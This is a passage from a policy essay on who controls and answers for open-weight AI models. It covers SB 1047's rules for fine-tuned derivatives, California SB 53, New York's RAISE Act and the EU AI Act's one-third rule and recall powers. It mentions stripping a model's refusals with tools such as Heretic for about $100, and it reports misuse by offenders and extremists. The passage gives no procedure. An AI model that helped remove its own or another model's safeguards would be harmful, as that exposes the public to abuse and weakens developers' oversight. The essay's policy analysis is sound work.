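Someone who runs a model on their own computer has complete control over it and can read everything it produces, change its weights, and stop it at any moment. There may be nobody else who can do any of these things. The developer gets no logs, the platform's involvement ended with the download, and there is no host. The model can also run without an internet connection.

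For most people, running a model privately on their own device is harmless or beneficial. A doctor can summarise patients' notes without sending them to another company, and someone with a poor connection can keep working. The same privacy also protects people who do serious harm. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, has found that offenders prefer open models for making such images. Casper quotes the charity's explanation that these models run offline on the offender's own device, with few chances to moderate or detect their output.

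Outsiders therefore learn about local misuse mostly when users talk about it. Michigan Public reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, another person recommended Heretic to a user who wanted help with scam calls. Such reports show that some people attempt this kind of misuse, or at least say they do, but not how many others succeed without talking about it.

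The remaining controls act on the model's surroundings. A social network can remove a faked image, a bank can stop a suspicious payment, and police can seize a suspect's computer. These measures may prevent a great deal of harm, but they begin only when the model's output reaches someone else. The developer also learns little about the model from them, because a bank that stops a fraudulent payment usually does not know which model wrote the letter behind it, or whether a model wrote it at all.

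### Whether more overseers mean more control

Supporters of open weights argue that publishing a model brings in capable people to help keep it safe. Tse and colleagues argue that outside researchers can check a developer's claims, look inside the model for faults, and test it with the same tools an attacker would use. They also argue that security teams can adapt the model and run it on their own machines, so those teams don't depend on a few companies during an emergency.

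Openness helps much more with finding faults in a model than with correcting them. Some kinds of research need access to the weights, and a developer's own staff will miss faults that thousands of outsiders might find.

Suppose a university researcher discovers that a popular open model writes insecure code whenever a request mentions a certain bank, a fault the researcher might never have found in a closed model. The researcher can publish the finding, tell the developer, and ask platforms to add a warning. Careful deployers will then switch to a corrected version. But the researcher can't change the copies that other people already have, or find all the derivatives that inherited the fault. If someone did discover the same fault in a closed model, its developer could correct it for every customer within days.

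Tse and colleagues accept that the benefits depend on people having the skills and coordination to act on what they find. Coordination is currently poor. Participants in NIST's workshops weren't sure where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and Rao and colleagues cite the lack of a central body to receive such reports. Casper and colleagues add that some major open-weight developers don't consistently offer legal protection to researchers who test their safeguards in good faith. Both problems look fixable with modest resources, and fixing them would make the extra overseers considerably more useful.

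The argument that open models help defenders is strongest where defenders control the system under attack. A hospital's security team can use an open model to find and fix flaws in the hospital's own software, even though it has no control over the attacker's copy of the model. A woman whose neighbour makes fake nude pictures of her has no such option. An open model may help someone build a better detector for such pictures, but she still depends on a website to use it.

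Spreading control among many parties also guards against its abuse. A single government order withdrew Fable 5, but no such order could withdraw a model that hundreds of companies host. Weidmann goes further and argues that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will stay in power forever. The worry about concentrated power is reasonable, but it is a better argument for having many hosts and owners of good models than for removing every refusal.

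*Responsibility follows control* proposes rules for each party that still has a decision to make, much as governments regulate driving. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers must pass a test, and bars can lose their licences. Hosts would be an obvious addition to the essay's list of developers, distributors, product builders and users, because they can see misuse as it happens. Such rules would work best on companies that are easy to find and have something to lose. They would affect someone running an abliterated model at home only after that person had been identified.

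## Responsibility for fine-tuned derivatives in California's SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024 was probably the furthest any legislature went in trying to settle when a modified model stops being the original developer's responsibility. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February, and three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Judging by LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) and the bill's headings, it went through ten amended versions. The Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so no court ever interpreted it.

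The bill covered only "critical harms", which it defined as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage, and other harms of similar severity. It did not cover scam letters or fake nude pictures.

### The final definitions

The version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that the California Legislature sent to the governor depends on three definitions. They measure training by the number of arithmetic operations and by what that computing would cost at average cloud prices.

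- Covered model. This is a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model also counts if the fine-tuning took at least 3 x 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.
- Covered model derivative. This is an unmodified copy of a covered model, a copy altered in some way other than fine-tuning, a copy combined with other software or, roughly, a copy whose fine-tuning fell short of the line above.
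- Full shutdown. This means stopping the training of a covered model, and stopping any covered model or derivative that the developer controls.

Under SB 1047, a company whose fine-tuning created a new covered model would have become that model's developer, with all of a developer's duties. A company whose fine-tuning stayed below the bill's thresholds would have had no duties as a developer, though other laws would still have applied to it. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the thresholds for computing operations but not the dollar thresholds, except to adjust them for inflation.

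### Fine-tuning on either side of the line

Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model with 2 x 10^26 operations at a price of 10^18 operations per dollar, at which the two training thresholds coincide. Training costs $200 million, so the model is a covered model.

Suppose a drug company downloads a model's weights and spends $20 million fine-tuning them on chemistry data, using 2 x 10^25 operations. That is below the bill's compute threshold, so the result is a derivative and the company doesn't have to write a safety protocol. The original developer's duty of care extends to the fine-tuned model, even if the developer has never heard of the company.

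If the drug company spends $40 million instead, it uses 4 x 10^25 operations, crosses both thresholds and becomes the developer of a new covered model. Before fine-tuning starts, it has to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. It also has to assess the model before using or releasing it and hire an outside auditor every year. The original developer is no longer responsible for the chemistry model as a derivative, but its protocol must still explain how its tests address the possibility that someone will use its model to create another dangerous one.

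SB 1047's definition of a derivative is flawed for low-cost fine-tuning. Read literally, it covers a copy fine-tuned with fewer operations than the bill's threshold only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

| Fine-tuning of a covered model | Operations | Cost | Status, read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | 10^20 | $100 | Neither |
| Chemistry, smaller run | 2 x 10^25 | $20 million | Derivative |
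| Chemistry, larger run | 4 x 10^25 | $40 million | New covered model |
| Larger run after prices fall by 80% | 4 x 10^25 | $8 million | Neither |

The first row is almost certainly a drafting mistake. Thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* assumes that fine-tuned models remain derivatives until they reach the threshold, and the bill required courts to interpret it liberally. The mistake might not have mattered much anyway, because the developer had to account for any later modification in its tests, including the removal of safeguards, regardless of the modification's cost.

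The last row shows a more serious gap. As computing got cheaper, a company could have done a very large fine-tuning run without becoming a developer, and the original developer could have argued that the result was no longer its derivative.

### How the bill changed between February and August

Under the first version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a modified copy of a model counted as a derivative no matter how much anyone changed it. Only a model trained entirely independently fell outside that definition. Even if the drug company had spent $500 million on fine-tuning, the original developer would have kept nearly all the duties.

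Before release, the developer had to put in place reasonable safeguards to stop people from using a derivative to cause a critical harm, or from using the model to create such a derivative. It also had to set reasonable requirements for anyone who made derivatives. A developer could avoid these duties if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability, including one that would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model.

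The shutdown duty went further, covering all copies and derivatives on computers in the possession of "a person", which included any individual or company. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, called this a kill switch. No developer could have built one for published weights. In Leveson's terms, the developer had to take a control action but had no channel for carrying it out.

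Wiener narrowed the shutdown duty on 5 June. In that version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a shutdown covered only machines held by the original developer or by the operator of a large computing cluster. The shutdown also excluded models supplied under a licence that was not individually negotiated, an exclusion that seems meant for open-weight models.

The same amendments introduced the first fine-tuning threshold. A model stopped being a derivative once somebody had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the compute used to train the original. The drawback is that a modifier must know how much compute the developer used, so the June version of the bill required developers to give modifiers enough information to work this out. The EU later chose a relative threshold of this kind for modifiers.

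For a hearing on 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) proposed replacing the percentage with a fixed 3 x 10^25 operations. It also limited the shutdown of derivatives to those "controlled by a developer". The shutdown of the original model did not yet have that qualification, but it did in the bill the legislature passed.

The committee also amended the bill to make developers responsible for both covered models and derivatives. Earlier versions exempted derivatives from most duties, so a developer could have copied its own model to other machines and claimed that the copy was exempt.

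The dollar threshold for fine-tuning came last, in amendments dated 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in a public explanation, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, that nobody who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have any obligations, and that no agency could change this. To become a developer, someone also had to do the whole threshold amount of fine-tuning themselves. If two companies each added 2 x 10^25 operations in turn, neither would become a developer, unless they had coordinated to evade the rule.

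Calvin presents the threshold as protection for the open-source ecosystem. It protects people who fine-tune open models but doesn't help a company that publishes weights, which would prefer responsibility to pass to modifiers sooner.

### What reasonable care required

Until August, the bill required a developer's safety protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that neither its model nor any derivative posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version required reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence cases. A developer that tested carefully but still missed a danger might have met that standard.

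The bill required the developer to write a protocol before training that included a procedure for testing whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess the risk, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat its tests, and put safeguards in place. It also had to take reasonable care to make any critical harm traceable to the model or derivative responsible, which for open weights would probably have meant fingerprints or watermarks. The developer could not release the model if there was still an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

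In July, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) pointed out that the bill's ban on releasing dangerous models did not mention private use. The final version also barred developers from using a dangerous model in their own business.

To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, whether it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it investigated the risks. The comparison with other developers might have raised standards over time. Once several companies had fine-tuned their own models to find the worst case, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, a company that skipped this step would have looked careless. But none of the factors specifically addressed open weights, so a developer could not have known how much margin to leave for modifications it had not tried.

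SB 1047 exempted developers from only some duties for copies of their models that they didn't control. They didn't have to shut down those copies or report safety incidents that affected only those copies. But their duty to take care before release covered derivatives, whoever controlled them. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described liability as limited to models that developers "directly control", but the bill's final text doesn't support that description.

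I think this was a sensible way to divide the duties. It follows Leveson's distinction between developing a system and operating it, because the developer is responsible for the decision to publish but doesn't have to shut down copies outside its control.

A developer that broke these rules faced a civil penalty if the violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model ($20 million for the $200 million model above), and 30% for later violations. Courts could also award damages. The developer couldn't use a licence to pass this liability to the people who downloaded its model, because the bill made such terms void.

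The bill would also have required companies that operate large computing clusters to identify customers who used enough computing to train a covered model, ask about their purpose, and be able to shut down the machines those customers used. This would have given computing providers some of the feedback they lack, but it would have missed someone running an altered model on a few rented machines.

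### Whether a developer can foresee modifications

The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, made the main objection about derivatives, which was that developers "may be held liable for downstream uses over which they have no control" (quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection). It argued that liability should rest with the user who intended harm, because the developer could not foresee or block every possible use. The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, told the Senate committee that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm", including harm by third parties who used their models.

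The Assembly committee supported the bill but had a more technical doubt about the fine-tuning line. It compared two figures:

- According to leaked specifications, which the committee warned might be unreliable, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens.
- OpenAI's guidance implied that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens.

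A model's behaviour might therefore change after further training on about one 65-millionth of the amount of text used in its original training. Yet under the bill, the original developer remained responsible for the model after fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the original computing power. The committee wrote that "it is not clear that this is possible", and its solution was to let regulators adjust the threshold later.

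The bill's supporters answered parts of this. Wiener, quoted in MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, stressed that the duties fell on "well-resourced developers", not on startups. Calvin replied that a developer would be liable only if its model had materially enabled the harm, and not if an attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill, but the statements that the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes from them don't discuss derivatives.

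The bill's design suggests a better answer than any of these. Only the developer can test a model before its release, and cheap modifications are easy to foresee. A developer can know that somebody will remove its model's refusals without knowing who. Researchers had already done this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a developer can do the same to its own model, then test what it no longer refuses and what it can do.

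It is much harder to foresee what the drug company will do with $20 million and its own chemistry data, because the developer doesn't have that data and may not think of the project. In its worst-case test of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but a modifier could spend ten times that without becoming a developer under SB 1047. The foreseeability objection is therefore weak for cheap modifications and fairly strong for expensive ones just below the threshold for becoming a developer.

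A lower spending threshold would have better matched what developers can test, but it would have imposed duties on smaller companies, which the sponsors wanted to avoid. The bigger problem is that all responsibility passed from the original developer to the fine-tuner at a single threshold. A company that spent $9 million on making a model better at virology would have had the money and knowledge to test the result, but no duty to do so. Requiring such a company to test only what it had changed would have been fairer to the original developer, and probably safer.

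### Which objections the amendments met

The amendments fully resolved the objection to the kill switch. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told the open-source community that it could "rest easy" about the issue, and the final definition confirms this.

The amendments only partly met the objection about unforeseeable modifications. They replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care, a more forgiving standard, and would have relieved the original developer of responsibility for derivatives that cost more than $10 million in computing to fine-tune. But very few modifiers spend that much, so the original developer would have remained responsible for nearly all derivatives.

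The bill would still have made it harder to publish the strongest models, because a model that was safe enough on a monitored service could pose an unreasonable risk as a download. Developers of open models could fairly complain about this disadvantage, but it reflects the fact that they have less control over a model after release.

Wiener rejected the Chamber of Commerce's argument that only the malicious user should be liable, and I think he was right. Someone who uses a model to cause mass casualties can't compensate the victims, and punishing them afterwards doesn't make the next release safer.

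A developer also could not excuse a release just by pointing to a rival's model. The bill ignored harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find from sources other than covered models. This would have limited the gradual build-up of risk that marginal-risk tests allow. Under Calvin's point about material enablement, developers might still have been able to make some of the argument about rivals' models.

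The Chamber of Progress also warned that the bill would entrench the largest developers by favouring models built on theirs. The August amendments did not fix this and may have made it slightly worse. A company could have fine-tuned an existing covered model for $9 million without taking on any of the bill's duties, but it would have taken on all of them if it had trained its own model at the same scale as the original.

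### The veto

Newsom (2024) argued in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He did not mention derivatives, fine-tuning or open weights. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. California passed a narrower law, SB 53, the following year.

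His objection to size and cost also applies to derivatives, though he didn't make that connection. If someone fine-tuned a small model into a dangerous one, the bill would not have covered it, because the original was not a covered model. The cost of fine-tuning is also a poor measure of danger. Removing a model's refusals might cost $100, while a $40 million run might only improve its translations.

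But the fine-tuning threshold also determined who had to do the testing, and cost is a more reasonable basis for that, because a company that can spend over $10 million on computing can usually afford to test the resulting model.

Newsom's focus on how a system is used would suit rules for a hospital or bank that installs a model, but it is much harder to apply to a developer that publishes weights without knowing who will use them.

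## How current law divides duties between developer and modifier

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The new law mainly requires developers to publish how they manage risk and to report serious incidents. It has no category for derivative models, no shutdown duty and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. New York's RAISE Act is similar. The EU's AI Act goes further by also requiring developers of the most capable models to reduce the risks those models pose. The European Commission also has a rule for deciding when a modifier takes on a developer's duties.

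### Whose computation counts in California and New York

Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A frontier developer is someone who has trained or started to train such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on it.

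A developer therefore can't stay under the threshold of 10^26 operations by dividing its own training into stages. If it trains a model with 8 x 10^25 operations and later adds 3 x 10^25, the total is 1.1 x 10^26 and the law applies. If another company does the second stage, the finished model could be exactly the same, but the most natural reading is that neither company is a frontier developer, because neither has used 10^26 operations itself.

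A court could read the clause more broadly and count the original training towards the modifier's total. Anyone who spent $100 on removing a frontier model's refusals would then become a frontier developer. The legislature can hardly have meant this, since it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". On the narrower reading, the drug company that spent $40 million on chemistry training in the SB 1047 example has no duties under SB 53. It would have to spend about $100 million, at the same prices, before it had any.

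New York reached the same position by amending its law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, an amended version that follows California's law much more closely, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same clause on computation as California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

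### Duties that continue after the weights are public

Under both laws, deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts as deployment. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys the model, listing intended uses and any general restrictions. A large frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. This is the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

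Models that others derive from the original matter at this stage, though neither law mentions them. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the developer's deployment will materially contribute to such harm, and a developer that publishes weights can foresee that somebody will remove the model's refusals. A large developer should therefore assess what the model can do without them. But the developer chooses its own thresholds and methods. It breaks the law if it departs from its published framework, but publishing a model that turns out to be dangerous is not itself a violation.

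After publication, a large developer must still follow its framework and review it every year. It must issue a new transparency report if it releases a substantially modified version itself, but not if somebody else does. Every frontier developer must also avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. California requires the report within 15 days of discovery, and New York requires it within 72 hours of the developer knowing enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened.

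The two laws are less clear about whether a developer must report an incident involving someone else's derivative. Both cover incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models" but don't define when a modified copy stops being the developer's model. Hochul's agreement with the legislature, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), allowed for such reports by letting a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when "an unaffiliated third party" had modified the model. The amended act omits that language but preserves a large developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible. A cautious developer would report the incident and explain what it doesn't know.

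Both laws treat unauthorised modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury as a reportable incident. This category probably does not apply to open weights, because a licence such as Apache 2.0 authorises everyone to modify them. A death or injury resulting from such a modification would be reportable only if it qualified in another way, for example as harm from a catastrophic risk.

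The larger difficulty is that a developer can't report an incident until it learns of it, and it may learn only from the news. Members of the public, including hosts and researchers, can also report incidents to both states, at least when the harm is very serious. The state agencies must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

Under New York's act, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Victims cannot sue under it.

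Officials could still clarify how the laws treat derivatives. New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the RAISE Act. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", though it can't change them itself.

### Attempts to override state law

By the end of November 2026, no federal statute had overridden either law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes attempts to do so by other means. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that federal rules could displace laws like Colorado's AI Act. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president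 nor the commission can displace state laws alone.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, could have more effect. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the two state laws. States could still regulate deployers and users. A company that fine-tunes a model and puts it in a product might count as either a developer or a deployer, so a state could not be sure it was allowed to make such companies test their derivatives. In November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand, and Democrats take control of the House in January.

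A federal law wouldn't necessarily do more about derivative models than state laws do. The frontier-model rules in another draft, the Great American AI Act, closely track those laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, even for free. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that when a company uploads weights to a site run by somebody else, the company is the provider, not the site.

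Providers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the most advanced models. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

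The Act does not specify when a modifier becomes a provider. According to the Commission, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modifier used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model.

The Commission chose a proportion because the computation needed for training grows with the size of the model as well as the amount of data. If N is the number of weights and D the amount of training data, computation is roughly proportional to N x D. Fine-tuning doesn't usually change N, so it cancels out:

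modifier's share = (N x D of the new data) / (N x D of the original data) = new data / original data

A modifier therefore crosses the threshold when it trains on about a third as much data as the original developer did. For a model trained on 13 trillion tokens, the leaked figure for GPT-4, that would be about 4.3 trillion tokens. Comparing amounts of data works less well when the model learns from many of its own attempts, because generating those attempts also takes computing power.

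If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 x 10^24) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

A modifier that becomes a provider usually has to document only its own changes and the data it added. This limit is sensible, but it doesn't fully apply to models with systemic risk, where the modifier must assess and reduce risk and notify the Commission. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

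In managed fine-tuning, the company that runs the service may count as the modifier, rather than its customer. The Commission decides this case by case and treats control of the weights as an important factor, so a developer that fine-tunes a model for customers and keeps the weights could remain responsible for the result.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

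### The exemption for open-source models

Providers of open-source models don't have to prepare the technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. Those based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data, because people can learn little about either from published weights.

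The exemption depends on a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A limit on the number of users disqualifies a licence, so terms like Llama's would not meet the condition. Proportionate safety restrictions are acceptable, and so are identity checks that don't discriminate unfairly. A model behind a gated download could still lose the exemption if the developer collected users' personal data there and used it for marketing, since the Commission treats this as similar to charging a price.

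The exemption for open models ends once a model poses systemic risk. The Commission justifies the exemption partly by the benefits of open models for research and innovation, and partly by the transparency of publishing the weights and information about the model. Neither reason removes the need to test a dangerous model, and outsiders can't tell from the weights what the developer tested before release.

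A provider of a model with systemic risk has to keep assessing and reducing that risk throughout the model's life, including while others use it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the EU's voluntary code of practice recognises how hard this is for open-weight models and instead emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that will build on the model.

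### One derivative under two rules

The drug company's larger chemistry run from the SB 1047 example shows how much the choice of rule matters. The run used 4 x 10^25 operations on a model trained with 2 x 10^26. That exceeded SB 1047's threshold of 3 x 10^25, so the company would have become the developer of a new model.

The company used 20% of the original model's training computation to modify it. This is below the EU rule's threshold of 6.7 x 10^25 floating-point operations, so the company doesn't become a provider, and the original developer remains the only company with a model provider's duties.

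| Company's fine-tuning run | Share of original | EU guidelines | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 x 10^25, original figure known | 20% | Not a provider | New developer |
| 4 x 10^25, original figure impossible to know or estimate | Unknown | Provider | New developer |
| 7 x 10^25, original figure known | 35% | Provider | New developer |

The second row is odd because the company does exactly the same work as in the first, but takes on a provider's duties only because it doesn't know how much computation the developer used. The fallback threshold therefore applies, and the company's run is about 12 times that threshold. A developer could push responsibility onto its modifiers by keeping its computation secret. However, the modifier of an open-weight model can often estimate the developer's computation, since it can count the weights and may know roughly how much data the developer used.

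When the computation used to train the original model is known, the EU threshold for modifiers is always higher than SB 1047's would have been. SB 1047 covered only original models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a third of that is 3.3 x 10^25, which is above the bill's threshold of 3 x 10^25. The gap widens as models grow. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the EU threshold is 3.3 x 10^26, while SB 1047's would have stayed at 3 x 10^25 unless a state agency changed it.

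The EU rule, however, applies to smaller models. A company that adds 1.2 x 10^25 operations to a model trained with 3 x 10^25 has added 40% of the original compute, so it becomes a provider in the EU. SB 1047 would not have covered the original model or the modification, because the original model was too small.

### Cheap modifications that change safety

The one-third rule misses most of the modifications that matter for safety. Removing the refusals from the model in the example might take 10^20 operations, or one two-millionth of the original training compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and the guidelines note that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

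This division of duties is defensible for the removal of refusals, because the original developer can test for it in advance. Requiring a risk assessment from someone who runs Heretic at home would achieve very little.

The rule is much harder to defend for specialised training by a well-funded company. If an outside company used a tenth of the original computation to improve a model's hacking ability as much as Z.AI's later training improved GLM-5.3's, it would not be a provider under the one-third test, even though it would know far more about the new risk than the original developer. The same would be true if two companies each added 20% in turn.

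Merged models are another gap in the Commission's guidelines. Suppose somebody combines two models, each trained with 6 x 10^24 operations. Merging takes very little computing, but the Commission counts the training of both models towards the merged model's total, which comes to 1.2 x 10^25. The merged model is therefore above the threshold for systemic risk, although neither original model was. The guidelines don't make clear whether the person who merged them becomes a provider, because that depends on whether the original models' training also counts as part of the modification.

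The Commission could treat a dangerous modification that uses little computation as creating a new provider, because its underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model, and computation is only an indicator. But a company that relied on the one-third figure would have good reason to complain. It would be fairer to announce in advance that training a model with systemic risk on weapons-related biology or hacking triggers a duty to test the result, regardless of how much computation the training uses.

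Other parts of the AI Act don't depend on computation. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The ban could apply to someone who turns a small derivative into an app for making fake nude images. The wider rules for high-risk systems, such as those in regulated products, have been postponed to December 2027 and August 2028.

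### Recalling a model that people have downloaded

*Article 93* sets out the strongest power in the Act over general-purpose models. The European Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. Fines for breaking the Act's rules on these models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

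The provider of a hosted model could comply within hours with a request under Article 93 to restrict, withdraw or recall it, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew Fable 5. If the weights have been published, the provider can restrict the model by blocking EU downloads from pages it controls. It can withdraw the model by deleting its own copies from public sites and ending its hosted service, but it can't recall the copies people already have.

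Compliance would therefore have to mean reasonable effort. The Commission could require the provider to ask platforms and hosts to remove the model, warn every customer it can identify, publish a safer version, and report who cooperated. These steps might reach most businesses, but private copies would remain, and fining the provider would not remove them.

Article 93 also applies only to providers. If a modifier used 1% of the original computation to make a dangerous derivative, the Commission could ask the original developer to withdraw its own model, but the developer might have no access to the derivative. The modifier could delete the derivative from its page but wouldn't be a provider under the one-third test, so the Commission would have to argue that the change in risk made the modifier a provider anyway, or use another law against the site that hosts the file.

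The power is most useful before the weights are public. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, and it can learn this before training ends. The AI Office can then discuss a planned release while the developer still holds the only copies. During a staged release, the Office could also ask the developer to offer the model only through its own service until testing is complete.

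### Enforcement so far

The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office still prefers to start with technical discussions, which the Commission calls its "first tool of choice". Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The first reported use of the new powers came in September. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes requests for information that the Commission sent to developers of the most advanced models. The Commission, which did not name the developers, asked how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. An open-weight developer can answer the last question in detail only for the copies it runs itself. More than 30 companies received separate requests about copyright.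 The Commission did not ask any company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the reported requests.

Enforcement in California and New York will be harder to follow because both states exempt incident reports from public records laws. California's first anonymised summary is due from January 2027 and New York's from January 2028, so the public may not learn for some time whether any developer has reported an incident involving a derivative made by someone else.

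## Foreign open-weight models hosted in another country

AI laws in California, New York and the EU put most of their duties on the developer. If the developer is in China and has already published the weights, American and European authorities may have little power over it. They usually have much more power over the companies that run the model.

Suppose a hotel chain in Ohio pays AWS to run a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on Bedrock, and uses it to answer guests' messages. AWS's *Use product ID condition keys to control access* shows that Bedrock also offers Alibaba's Qwen models and models from MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Z.AI.

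### Who runs the model and where the messages go

DeepSeek trained the model and decided what it should refuse, but AWS runs a copy of the published weights on its own machines. When a guest writes to the hotel chain's assistant, the chain sends the message to AWS, and AWS sends back the answer. DeepSeek never sees the message and can't switch the assistant off.

The chain may never deal with DeepSeek. Anthropic sells Claude on Bedrock, and customers accept Anthropic's terms, but AWS offers the Chinese models outside its marketplace. A company that doesn't want its staff to use one of them can block it by model ID.

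Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). It has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and has paid none. Two congressional committees that investigated this use accept that user data is much less likely to go directly to China when the models run on American servers.

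A guest who asks DeepSeek's own app the same question sends it to a company under Chinese law. CyberScoop reported that one of those committees had earlier called the app and website a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering".

| | DeepSeek's own app | DeepSeek's model on Bedrock | The same model on the hotel chain's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | DeepSeek | AWS | The chain |
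| Who receives the messages | DeepSeek | The chain and AWS | The chain |
| Who can shut the model down | DeepSeek | AWS | The chain |
| Whose government can most easily order a shutdown | China's | The United States' | The United States' |

Chinese officials could order DeepSeek to hand over conversations from its app or to change its next model, but neither order would affect the copy of DeepSeek's model that AWS hosts on Bedrock. A US court could order AWS to hand over users' messages, if AWS had kept any.

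Chinese rules still influence the assistant through its weights, because Chinese developers train their models to respect political limits. A guest who asked about Taiwan's government might get an answer that reflects Chinese censorship, even though nobody in China would see the question. The hotel chain could probably remove much of this censorship by fine-tuning the model, if it noticed.

### What AWS can't learn from the weights

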